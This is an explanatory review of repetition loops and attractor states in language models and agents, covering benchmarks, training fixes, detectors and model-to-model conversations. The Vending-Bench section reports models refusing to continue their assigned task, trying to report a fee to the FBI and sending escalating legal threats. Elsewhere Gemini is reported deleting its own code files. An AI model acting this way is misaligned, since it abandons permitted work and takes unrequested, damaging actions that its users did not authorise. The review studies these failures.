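Raising the temperature narrows the gap in probability between the easy step and the alternatives. The table uses the earlier example, where restating the problem has a probability of 0.3 and each of the five candidates has a probability of 0.14.

| Temperature | Restate the problem | Take the correct step |
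|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

At temperature 1, the model no longer restates the problem endlessly, but it takes the correct step only 14% of the time, compared with 70% in its training texts. If any other step leads back to the same point, the model needs about seven attempts on average, versus 1.4 in those texts.

The graph puzzles gave similar results. In a version whose training routes sometimes included wrong paths, the model's routes at temperature 1 had an average length of 67.4, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The model solved 72.25% of the puzzles, while a perfect learner would have solved nearly all. In the version with five equally good choices, where the errors were small, the lengths were almost the same (29.56 and 29.92).

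At high temperatures, most of the loops disappeared, but the OpenThinker3 models still wrote longer answers than their teacher. Sampling is therefore a good remedy for small errors in a model's probabilities, but when the errors are large, it stops the answers from running on endlessly and still leaves them too long.

### LoopBench

*Circular Reasoning*, published by Zenghao Duan and colleagues in January 2026, studied loops with harder prompts and a wider range of models. Its test set, LoopBench, has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long calculations, such as computing a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require tracking many steps or conditions, as in the Tower of Hanoi or a puzzle about 30 people who may be lying.

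The table shows how often some of the models repeated groups of digits (number loops) or sentences (statement loops), at temperature 0.6 for the open models and with default settings for Claude:

| Model | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.14% | 44.86% | 62.00% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.14% | 37.14% | 56.29% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.00% | 36.00% | 50.00% |
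| Qwen3-8B | 18.86% | 10.43% | 29.29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.99% | 5.43% | 27.41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.43% | 4.29% | 30.72% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.14% | 6.29% | 15.43% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.76% | 0.57% | 25.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.43% | 0.29% | 4.71% |

Number loops were common in every kind of open model. Statement loops never exceeded 3% in base and instruction-tuned models at this temperature, which supports the idea that these loops come from the backtracking in reasoning models' training texts.

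Randomness also affected statement loops and number loops differently. When Duan and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1 and allowed sampling from more tokens, the rate of statement loops in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 61.43% to 3.86%, while the rate of number loops in Phi-4-reasoning rose from 19.71% to 38.86%.

Some of the number loops may be correct answers. Duan and colleagues count digits as looping when the repetition runs to more than 500 tokens, reasoning that no problem needs more than 500 digits. But one of their sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that writes one digit per token would be counted as looping for giving it. It is unclear how many of the problems have this flaw, but it makes the number-loop rates less reliable than the statement-loop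 rates.

### Does model size matter?

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and a model's size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Much of the disagreement arises because Duan and colleagues' total combines the two kinds of loop. In both the R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 families, statement loops became rarer as models grew, although the 14B and 32B versions differed little. Number loops did not follow this pattern. In Qwen3 they became more common, so the family's total hardly changed. The contest problems rarely set off number loops because they don't ask for hundreds of digits.

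The studies also tested different sets of models. Pipis and colleagues found their largest drop in looping between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Duan and colleagues tested no open model smaller than 7 billion. Models from different families also differ in training as well as size. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looped far less than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which shows that training can matter more than size, but size may still have an effect among models trained the same way.

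The decoding settings also differed. Duan and colleagues applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 to all their open models, which may suppress the simple loops that small models are most prone to. They also tried the 2025 contest problems, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on only two of the 30 (6.67%) at temperature 0.6, too few to show an effect of model size.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) supports a size effect with a different measure. In failed answers to the 2025 contest problems, it counted a loop whenever a model returned to a partial solution it had already found to be wrong. Under greedy decoding, this happened in 83% of failed answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 52% of those from the 7B version, compared with 48% and 38% under nucleus sampling. Larger models within a family therefore probably repeat their reasoning less, but they are no better at stopping a run of digits.

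### From repeated ideas to repeated words

Duan and colleagues also studied what happens just before a statement loop. They represented each sentence by the average of the network's final-layer vectors and sorted the sentences of an answer into 200 groups. In the answers they examined, the text began to cycle through the same few groups while its wording still varied, and exact repetition came later. The sentences in these groups included "Wait, maybe I need to think about the equation differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem."

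Words such as "Wait", "But" and "Maybe" were unusually frequent just before a loop, and the model's attention to them was higher than in answers that didn't loop. Duan and colleagues conclude that these words trigger the loop, but the evidence is correlational. A stuck model would write more of these words whatever had caused it to get stuck.

They attribute the persistence of a loop, once it has begun, to "V-shaped" attention. The model attends mainly to the first few tokens of the context, which act as attention sinks, and to the most recent ones, so attention is high at both ends of the context and low in the middle. A 40-token sentence fills the last 128 tokens after just over three copies. From then on, nearly all the recent tokens the model attends to belong to the loop, while the original problem is in the middle, which receives little attention.

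Attention has this shape in normal text as well, so the shape can't explain why a loop starts. It may plausibly explain why a loop continues, but Duan and colleagues didn't change the attention to see whether the loop would stop.

### Early warning

If ideas repeat before words do, a program could step in before the text becomes useless. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence i a score xᵢ based on the network's internal state, with higher scores for states that resemble a loop. A running total then adds up scores that stay high:

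Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score of normal text, and the alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Suppose r is 0.2, the threshold is 0.6, and the total must stay above it for two sentences. Scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 give totals of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2, so the alarm sounds at the fourth sentence. If low scores follow a single high one, the total falls back toward 0.

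Across eight models, the method gave early warning of 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before exact repetition began. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal answers. The test sets contained about as many looping answers as normal ones, a far higher share than in ordinary use. If 50 of 1,000 answers looped, then at R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's rates of 74% for early warnings and 24% for false alarms, the method would catch 37 loops early and interrupt 228 normal answers. Only 14% of its early alarms would be right.

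After an alarm, Duan and colleagues inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 88% of cases, compared with 80% when they waited for sentences to repeat before inserting it. They did not measure whether the answers were correct.

### Antidoom

Liquid AI's Antidoom, released in July 2026, changes the model instead of watching its output. It concentrates the training on the token that starts each loop:

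1. The model answers difficult prompts at a low temperature, and a program collects the answers that loop.
2. The program finds the first token of the first repeat. If the model wrote "Wait, let me check the sum" over and over, this is the second "Wait".
3. That token becomes the rejected choice. Up to 20 other tokens that the model considered likely at the same position become the preferred ones.
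4. Training raises the preferred tokens' logits relative to the rejected one and keeps the rest of the vocabulary close to its original logits.

This resembles the direct preference optimization that Cardoso and colleagues used for document transcription, but it compares single tokens instead of whole texts. In an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, the most common first token of a loop was "the" (11.39%), followed by "So" (4.51%). "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" together started about 8% of loops. The reflective words that Duan and colleagues emphasize therefore didn't begin most of this model's loops, though they may have come shortly before them.

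Liquid AI tested its own method and reports that the share of looping answers fell from 10.2% to 1.4% for the LFM model and, under greedy decoding, from 22.9% to 1% for Qwen3.5-4B. Scores on other tests also rose, which the company attributes entirely to the reduction in loops.

Liquid AI also found that many loops start with useful words such as "So" and "Wait", and that suppressing these words too strongly makes reasoning worse. The program therefore limits how often each one appears as the rejected choice. Training for too long often created new loops, so the company stops when the preferred tokens beat the rejected ones in 35% of the examples. Even a successful round can expose other tokens that start loops, so another round may be needed.

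After training, both models did worse at temperature 1 than at low temperatures. Liquid AI suggests that high temperatures had seemed to help reasoning mainly because they prevented loops. This agrees with Pipis and colleagues' view that a higher temperature is a stopgap, but two small models are limited evidence.

### Outside checks

One independent developer, jiguack, in *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, applied the method to Qwen3.5-9B and measured the result in August 2026 on 153 problems from MATH-500:

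| Version | Token limit | Looping answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,000 | 48.4% | 54.2% |
| Retrained | 8,000 | 19.6% | 68.0% |
| Original | 32,000 | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Retrained | 32,000 | 34.0% | 86.9% |
| Retrained, with repetition penalty of 1.1 | 32,000 | 16.3% | 85.0% |

The method clearly helped, but many more loops remained than in Liquid AI's tests. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the model, prompts and training examples all differed. Without retraining, a repetition penalty of 1.1 cut the loop rate at the shorter limit to 12.4%, a lower rate than retraining achieved, but it gave fewer correct answers (63.4%).

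These results come from a model description that nobody has reviewed. jiguack withdrew an earlier set of figures because 70 of the 100 test problems had also been used to create training examples. Two training runs with identical settings differed in accuracy by six percentage points, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect some of the waste. On 18 of the 153 problems at the longer limit, the original model found the correct answer and then kept rechecking it until it ran out of tokens. One response went through the same 228-word cycle 71 times.

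Another developer has used the method on much larger models. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, whose training includes a short stage based on Antidoom. This shows that the method is practical for large models, but not how many loops it removes.

### Penalties, retries and edited neurons

A penalty can miss loops in long reasoning if it covers too few recent tokens. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* notes that its server applied penalties only to the last 64 tokens by default, while many of the repeated passages were longer. With a presence penalty of 1.5 over the last 20,480 tokens, the version with a quarter of its experts solved 86 problems instead of 71, and the number of answers looping at the limit fell from 44 to 25. The paper also tries the simpler remedy of stopping a looping answer and drawing a new one,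 up to three times in all.

The DRY penalty does more harm. Chen and Wang found that it lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 14.2 percentage points, because the penalty grows with the length of the matching passage and a solution often has to restate an expression exactly. It can also be too weak for structured text. If a loop has at most five tokens between the line breaks and colons where DRY stops searching, the longest match is four tokens, and the common settings subtract at most 0.8 × 1.75² = 2.45 from the logit. A token's probability of 0.999 would fall only to 0.989. Chen and Wang's extended version, DRY-C, stopped loops from running to the limit in five models without lowering accuracy more than DRY did.

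Another option is to supply the start of the final answer once the model has used up its reasoning budget. On 49 contest problems, jiguack found that this raised the original Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 55.1% to 71.4% without making any correct answers wrong. But it gave correct answers to only 8 of the 22 problems that the model had failed to finish.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* removed exact loops by editing a model's neurons. In the 26B and 31B models, difficult factual questions then often led to endless self-correction instead. In one answer, the model generated thousands of tokens trying to name a television episode, saying that it was looping and then starting again. The edit could stop the repetition but couldn't supply the missing title. A detector of exact loops doesn't count such answers, so a lower loop rate can overstate the increase in questions the model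 finishes answering.

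## 2025 and 2026: agents that repeat the same action

An agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as running commands, searching the web or sending emails. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the model chooses an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model chooses again, until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. A loop inside a chain of thought only wastes tokens, but an agent stuck in a loop can also send unwanted messages or damage files.

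A model can choose single steps well and still loop. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) tested a model named Jev, which picked the right tool for all 200 one-step requests. In longer tasks, Jev often took the same action in the same situation three or more times. This happened in 44 of 134 household tasks, 64 of 100 map-reading tasks and 51 of 100 cooking tasks. Most of these runs failed, but 24 succeeded.

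### How a failed command gets repeated

Here is an invented log of an agent trying to test some code:

| Step | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | run_tests --file orders.py | Error: unknown option --file |
| 2 | run_tests --file orders.py | Error: unknown option --file |
| 3 | run_tests --file ./orders.py | Error: unknown option --file |
| 4 | run_tests --file orders.py --verbose | Error: unknown option --file |
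| 5 | run_tests --verbose --file orders.py | Error: unknown option --file |

By step 3, the context already contains an example of this error message followed by another "run_tests --file". An induction head that finds the earlier message would copy the command that came after it, even though that command failed. Each new attempt adds another example. The attempts needn't be identical, since Yan and colleagues found self-reinforcement even when only two tokens of a string stayed the same.

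But the record of an earlier attempt can also prevent a repeat. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) stopped runs of Qwen3-8B at 300 points and sampled the model's next action with and without the record of its latest completed action. The model repeated that action in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. A single record of an action therefore usually makes a repeat less likely, and copying can explain a loop only if it overcomes this effect.

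Agents may repeat actions more often as their history grows. When Qwen3-8B could see its full history, 2.3% of its first five steps were repeats, compared with 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. However, stuck runs may also last longer, which would raise the share of repeats among later steps.

### What detectors catch

The simplest safeguard is a limit on the number of steps, but the agent can still waste every step up to that limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes a detector that compares actions. It turns each tool name and its arguments into a short code called a hash, and reports a loop if two hashes match within a window of W steps:

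hash(aᵢ) = hash(aⱼ) for some i < j with j − i ≤ W

This rule would catch step 2 of the log, but it would also flag an agent that sensibly reruns its tests after each edit. Many systems therefore require more repeats. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ended a run when the same call occurred three times within six steps. The programming agent OpenHands checks for the same action and result four times in a row. Neither rule would flag anything in the log, because no command occurs more than twice, even if commands that differ only in the order of their arguments count as the same.

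*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) uses looser detectors that flag repeated patterns or stretches of similar behaviour and send the model a warning that suggests a different approach. A warning is safer than ending the run, because similar actions are often useful. Chen and colleagues found near-identical calls in about three-quarters of Qwen3-8B's tasks. These calls were more common in tasks the model solved, but exact repeats that returned the same result were more common in tasks it failed.

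Blocking a repeated action doesn't necessarily lead the model to a better one. Chen and colleagues refused every repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still proposed repeated calls in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block, and it solved almost the same share of tasks (25.3% with the block and 25.1% without it).

### Vending-Bench: fixation on a false belief

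An agent can also get stuck on a false belief or a pointless goal while its actions keep changing. Backlund and Petersson (2025) observed this in *Vending-Bench*, where models ran a simulated vending machine business. The model ordered stock by email, told a second program to fill the machine, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Its context held the latest 30,000 tokens, and it could save notes.

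Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, ended with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But it finished with more than it started with in only three of five runs, and every model had runs that went wrong.

The trouble usually started with a delivery. A supplier's email gave an expected arrival date, and the model tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. It could have solved the problem by checking again later, but some runs went very differently:

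- In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. At message 391 it refused to continue, and the run ended at message 1,076 with an empty reply.
- In its worst run, o3-mini wrote that it was advancing to the next day but didn't call the tool that would do so. It made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages.
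- Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money without sending the goods. It emailed the supplier every day, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second.

Haiku's emails kept changing, so a detector of repeated calls could have missed them. Blocking an email would not have corrected Haiku's false belief, but checking the inventory again would have shown that the goods had arrived. The o3-mini run began with the same false belief and ended in a mechanical loop, so a false belief can lead to a mechanical loop.

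Even a long fixation can end. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it inferred from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived, and it started selling again.

Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. Across nine models, the day when sales stopped barely correlated with the day when the context filled up (r = 0.17). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its context filled up. This is good evidence that a growing context wasn't the only cause, but some runs may still have failed because important messages had dropped out of the context.

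### Pokémon and the weight of past actions

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue. Although the model could read over a million tokens, the agent tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans once its history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. Google calls this observation anecdotal.

According to the description reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the agent's program replaced the list of recent actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns. Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini read the same context and pointed out problems in the play, including hallucinations. Such a critic could catch false beliefs as well as repeated moves, but because it read the same context, it could also accept a mistake already recorded there.

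### Gemini's self-reproach

In mid-2025, users of Google's Gemini posted examples of the model insulting itself after failing at programming tasks. One screenshot from June showed Gemini calling itself a fool that nobody could trust. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) reports that Gemini then deleted the code files it had created.

The best-known case came from a user who left Gemini building a compiler in the code editor Cursor. According to Windows Central's *Google's Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding*, the model was "cautiously optimistic" after one attempted repair but later wrote that it was going to have a stroke. PC Gamer (2025) reports that it called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and a series of universes, then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. At first only the end of the phrase changed, as in some other loops, and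 then the repetition became exact.

On 7 August 2025, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug". A Google DeepMind spokesperson said it affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that the company was still working on a fix but had already released updates to address it. Neither statement gave a technical cause. The figure doesn't show how often the bug affected long programming sessions, which may make up a small part of all traffic.

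A similar loop can occur in a single answer. In *What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?*, lmccall asked GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to recommend a program that maps the dependencies in code, and posted the output. The model recommended a tool called Repotoire, then repeated that name when it should have moved on to its next choice. The posted text has 37 lines that begin with "Repotoire", many followed by a remark such as "ignore", "stop looping" or "already done". Partway through, the model recommended another tool, Depwire, then returned to Repotoire.

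Each correction added another mention of Repotoire to the context, which could have made the next one more likely. A forum reply suggested that the model kept correcting itself instead of continuing, and that smaller models are more prone to this. Both explanations are plausible, but one transcript isn't enough to test them.

### A warning before the loop

In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Keyu Duan, Michael Shieh and colleagues looked for warning signs of loops in agents that work by typing commands. They calculated action entropy from the model's token probabilities. This entropy is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one next action.

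In runs that later looped, action entropy moved away from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before repetition began. The researchers detected this by using the Mann–Whitney U test to compare recent values with those from normal runs. The test pairs every recent value with every normal one and counts how often the recent value is higher. If the recent values are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and the normal ones are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, the recent value is higher in none of the nine pairs, which suggests a real drop.

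They then tried two responses. Adaptive temperature makes the choice of action more random, and summarization replaces the agent's history with a shorter account. The table shows the share of runs that looped:

| Model | No change | Adaptive temperature | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Raising the temperature prevented slightly more loops, but the researchers favour summarization because it better preserved the accuracy of strong models. Most loops still occurred with either method, so the early warning is better at predicting loops than these methods are at preventing them.

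Randomness can also come from outside the model. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) sometimes gave an agent false information about the state of its task. Under moderate noise, the agent repeated fewer action sequences and succeeded more often. Success was lower where loops were more common (r = −0.69), but this correlation doesn't show that fewer loops caused the improvement.

Chen and colleagues found that summarization had the opposite effect, raising Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 29.0% to 57.3%. Keyu Duan's group had summarized in response to signs of a loop, in runs that could last hundreds of turns, where a summary can remove many copies of a failed command. Chen and colleagues summarized whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens, in runs that averaged about 15 steps. In such short runs, a summary may mainly remove the record that would have prevented a repeat. Most of the added loops did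 involve actions that the program had already summarized.

Agents still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs when the summary included an explicit list of past actions.

Khanal and colleagues measured a different kind of breakdown, which they call a meltdown. They calculated the entropy of the mix of tools an agent used in its last five steps and looked for a sudden rise. This entropy is zero if the agent calls the same tool five times, so the measure detects disorganized behaviour but misses the simplest loops. The highest meltdown rate, 19%, occurred among the strongest of the ten open models they tested. They attribute this to more ambitious plans, but entropy could also rise suddenly when a capable agent uses several tools in quick succession.

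### Repair without a test

An agent can also undo and redo its own work. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two models to find and fix bugs in short C++ programs, without giving them test results. Each request contained only the current code, so the model had no record of its earlier changes. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether each change fixed a faulty program or broke a correct one.

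The table shows the rates per round under greedy decoding, for runs that started with correct programs:

| Model | Type of edit | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One small change | 6.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | One small change | 4.1% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% |

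If the repair rate α and damage rate β stayed constant, the share of correct programs would approach α / (α + β). For Gemini's small changes, that share would be 0.062 / 0.355, or about 17%. The rates actually depended on the starting program. When Gemini rewrote whole files that were initially faulty, it repaired programs more often than it damaged them (10.1% against 7.3%).

In many runs, the model fell into a cycle of adding a change and later removing it, and some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program. With greedy decoding and no history, returning to an earlier version guarantees that the cycle continues. Cycles were more common when the model made small changes, perhaps because rewriting the whole file makes it easier to keep the program consistent.

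Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen's internal activity associated with reporting a bug. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction stopped the edits, so every correct program was preserved but every faulty one was left unrepaired. The model needed a better way to distinguish correct programs from faulty ones, such as an external test.

Pipeline Mag's *The Repair Loop Has No Brakes* (2026), an AI-written article, describes another study in which all seven models improved when given real error messages and up to five attempts at each problem. This second-hand report fits the explanation, but we would expect some improvement anyway if each run stopped as soon as the program passed, because extra attempts could only help.

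### Loop rates and long tasks in 2026

Chen and colleagues report loop rates for several recent models on CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that require many tool calls. They counted a run as looping if the agent repeated even one call with the same arguments and got the same result.

| Model | Full history | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
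| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |

These rates include repeats that the agent soon stopped. The Gemini results come from one run per setting, and the program summarized Gemini's history after only 1,400 tokens, far fewer than the models can read. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 47.6% of its looping runs and 11.7% of the others. Loops probably contributed to some failures, but harder tasks may also have caused both the looping and the failures.

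Training can make these loops much rarer. Chen and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train models to prefer the agent's next new action over the repeated one. Qwen3-8B's loop rate with summaries fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate hardly changed (25.1% to 25.9%). At points where the original model had looped, the trained model was much more likely to end the task (24.0% against 3.6%), so it partly learned to stop earlier. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%, while its loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9%.

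Agents can now complete very long tasks despite these problems. In Khanal and colleagues' tests, three open models succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person at least two hours. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, a leading model, could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a 50% success rate.

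Agents that loop as persistently as o3-mini did in Vending-Bench could not regularly achieve such results. But METR's figure is based on agents succeeding in only half their attempts, and an agent can loop briefly and still succeed. The figure shows that loops no longer generally prevent agents from completing long tasks, but not how often the strongest agents still get stuck.

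## 2025 and 2026: mechanical loops compared with convergence on a theme

Agents get stuck during tasks, but models can also settle into a pattern without a task. When two copies of a chat model talk freely, separate conversations often end on the same subject or in the same tone, although the wording varies. Researchers use the word "attractor" for both this thematic convergence and mechanical loops, so the two are easy to confuse. Four sets of experiments from 2025 and 2026 show where they differ and overlap.

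### Paraphrases that alternate between two versions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. In each round the model produced ten candidates at temperature 0.6, and the most probable one became the next input. The researchers measured how closely each version resembled the one two rounds earlier:

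τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here M is the number of rounds, the sum runs from i = 3 to M, and d is the edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Perfect alternation between two versions gives τ = 1, but so does a text that never changes, so τ alone isn't enough to identify a cycle. Wang and colleagues therefore compared every version with every other. Versions an even number of rounds apart were more alike than neighbouring versions, which indicates a two-step cycle. The value of τ was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

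The cycle was often approximate. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased whole paragraphs with a prompt that demanded varied grammar, τ fell from 0.80 to 0.67. Even then, the average distance between a text and the version two rounds earlier was only 0.33, compared with 0.68 between a text and its direct paraphrase.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to self-reinforcement, and also point out that paraphrasing is reversible. Reversibility explains the cycles better. Each request contained only the latest version, so earlier copies could not make another copy more likely, as they do in ordinary generation. A paraphrase has to differ from its source, and the source is itself a good paraphrase of the result. If B is the most probable rewording of A, and A is the most probable rewording of B, the model alternates between them. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required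 something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps.

### Two copies of a model in conversation

A conversation keeps its earlier messages in the context, so repetition can reinforce itself. In February 2026, a researcher ran informal experiments in which two copies of a model talked for 30 turns. Each copy was told to be a helpful assistant, and each conversation began with one of five open-ended prompts, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want."

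Each leading model tended towards its own kind of ending. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 designed and kept revising frameworks and procedures. When the researcher asked them to discuss climbing instead, they moved from climbing grades to drafting short explanations of why grades differ between gyms. They then repeatedly sent each other the same two lines, "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale."

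The researcher also tested checkpoints of Olmo 3, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training. With the checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning, the conversations fell into exact two-message cycles by turns 2 to 11. In one cycle, a copy of the model said that as an AI it had no personal desires, and the other copy thanked it for its understanding. The simulated chatbots of 2016 had similarly alternated between two stock lines.

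After the next stage, direct preference optimization, the copies wrote programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot advanced. Early in the reinforcement learning that followed, they discussed physics and biology. By step 2,300, four of five conversations had turned into calm, very short statements such as "Just being. Together." With five conversations per checkpoint, only large differences like these are meaningful.

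Compression ratios support the claim that exact repetition declined. A reader calculated them for the saved conversations, and a higher ratio means more repetition. For a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the ratios were 17.0 to 53.7 for 13 files from supervised fine-tuning, 15.9 for the file from preference optimization, and 14.6 to 17.3 for four files from reinforcement learning.

The best-known case of thematic convergence comes from the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic analysed 200 30-turn conversations between two copies of the model. In 90% to 100% of them, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. Most conversations then moved through mutual gratitude to cosmic unity, a pattern Anthropic named the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. In Asterisk's interview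 *Claude Finds God* (2025), an Anthropic researcher recalls being struck that "every one of these conversations seemed to follow a very similar pattern".

### Debates among seven models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) assigned the subject of each conversation, whereas open-ended prompts let the model choose it. Seven models debated 20 controversial topics, such as free college tuition, for 20 turns each, with one participant supporting the proposal and the other opposing it. Some debates paired a model with itself, and others paired two different models.

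The researchers converted each message into a vector and subtracted the average vector for its topic. To test whether the model or the topic had more influence on where a debate ended, they used the silhouette score, which compares a point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means that the groups overlap heavily. The final messages scored 0.066 when grouped by model and −0.032 when grouped by topic. The researchers conclude that where a debate ended depended more on the model than on the topic.

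This evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The score for models is close to zero, and subtracting each topic's average removes much of what messages on the same topic have in common, so the comparison favours the model from the start. According to the paper's appendix, the endpoints still depend on the topic.

A separate score has a different problem. For model A, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between its final messages and those of the closest other model B, and divided it by A's own spread. They treat values above 1 as a sign that the models occupy separate regions. But the average squared distance between two sets of points is always:

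W(A) + W(B) + D²

Here W is a set's spread, the average squared distance from its centre, and D is the distance between the two centres. This sum divided by W(A) is always at least 1, and it equals 2 for two identical sets. The reported scores range from 1.50 to 4.08, so the fact that they are above 1 doesn't establish that the sets are separate.

An attractor should also draw different starting points together. This part of the analysis covered eight models, one of which had shorter debates. For three models, the final messages on different topics were closer together than the first messages, and for the other five they were farther apart.

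Other checks support Ko and Geiping better. Repeated runs of selected models ended in similar regions, and so did conversations in which neither participant had a side to defend. The models also had recognizable habits. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the others. An automated judge scored it 0.331 on this behavior, compared with 0.116 for Qwen 3.5. Other models began to comment on the conversation more when they debated Haiku.

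The researchers measured a partner's influence by how far a model moved along the line from its own usual endpoint to its partner's. A value of 0 means that the model did not move along this line, and 1 means that it moved as far as its partner's endpoint. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano.

In *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026), Bricknell gave DeepSeek-V3 1,000 long conversations from a public collection and asked after each one which part of the model was "most alive right now". The answers formed five groups and depended considerably on the content of the conversation. A simple classifier given only the conversation predicted the group with a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reader objected that the unusual question might have created the groups, and Bricknell had not tried a different one.

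### What has been measured and what is only expected

The table compares the two patterns, using these four cases and the earlier experiments on loops.

| Property | Mechanical loop | Thematic convergence |
|---|---|---|
| What recurs | The same words or actions (measured) | A subject, tone or habit in varied wording (measured) |
| Next-token entropy | Falls as copies accumulate (measured) | Stays well above zero while wording varies (expected) |
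| Higher temperature | Usually fewer loops (measured) | New wording, same theme (expected) |
| Rewording the context | Weakens the cycle (measured for paraphrases) | Little effect (expected) |
| Changing the partner | Cycle continues (measured for paraphrases) | Endpoint moves partway towards the partner's (measured) |
| Fresh runs | Different phrase for each prompt (expected) | Same theme returns (measured) |
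| Training stage | Common in Olmo after fine-tuning (measured, few runs) | Calm tone late in Olmo's reinforcement learning (measured, few runs) |

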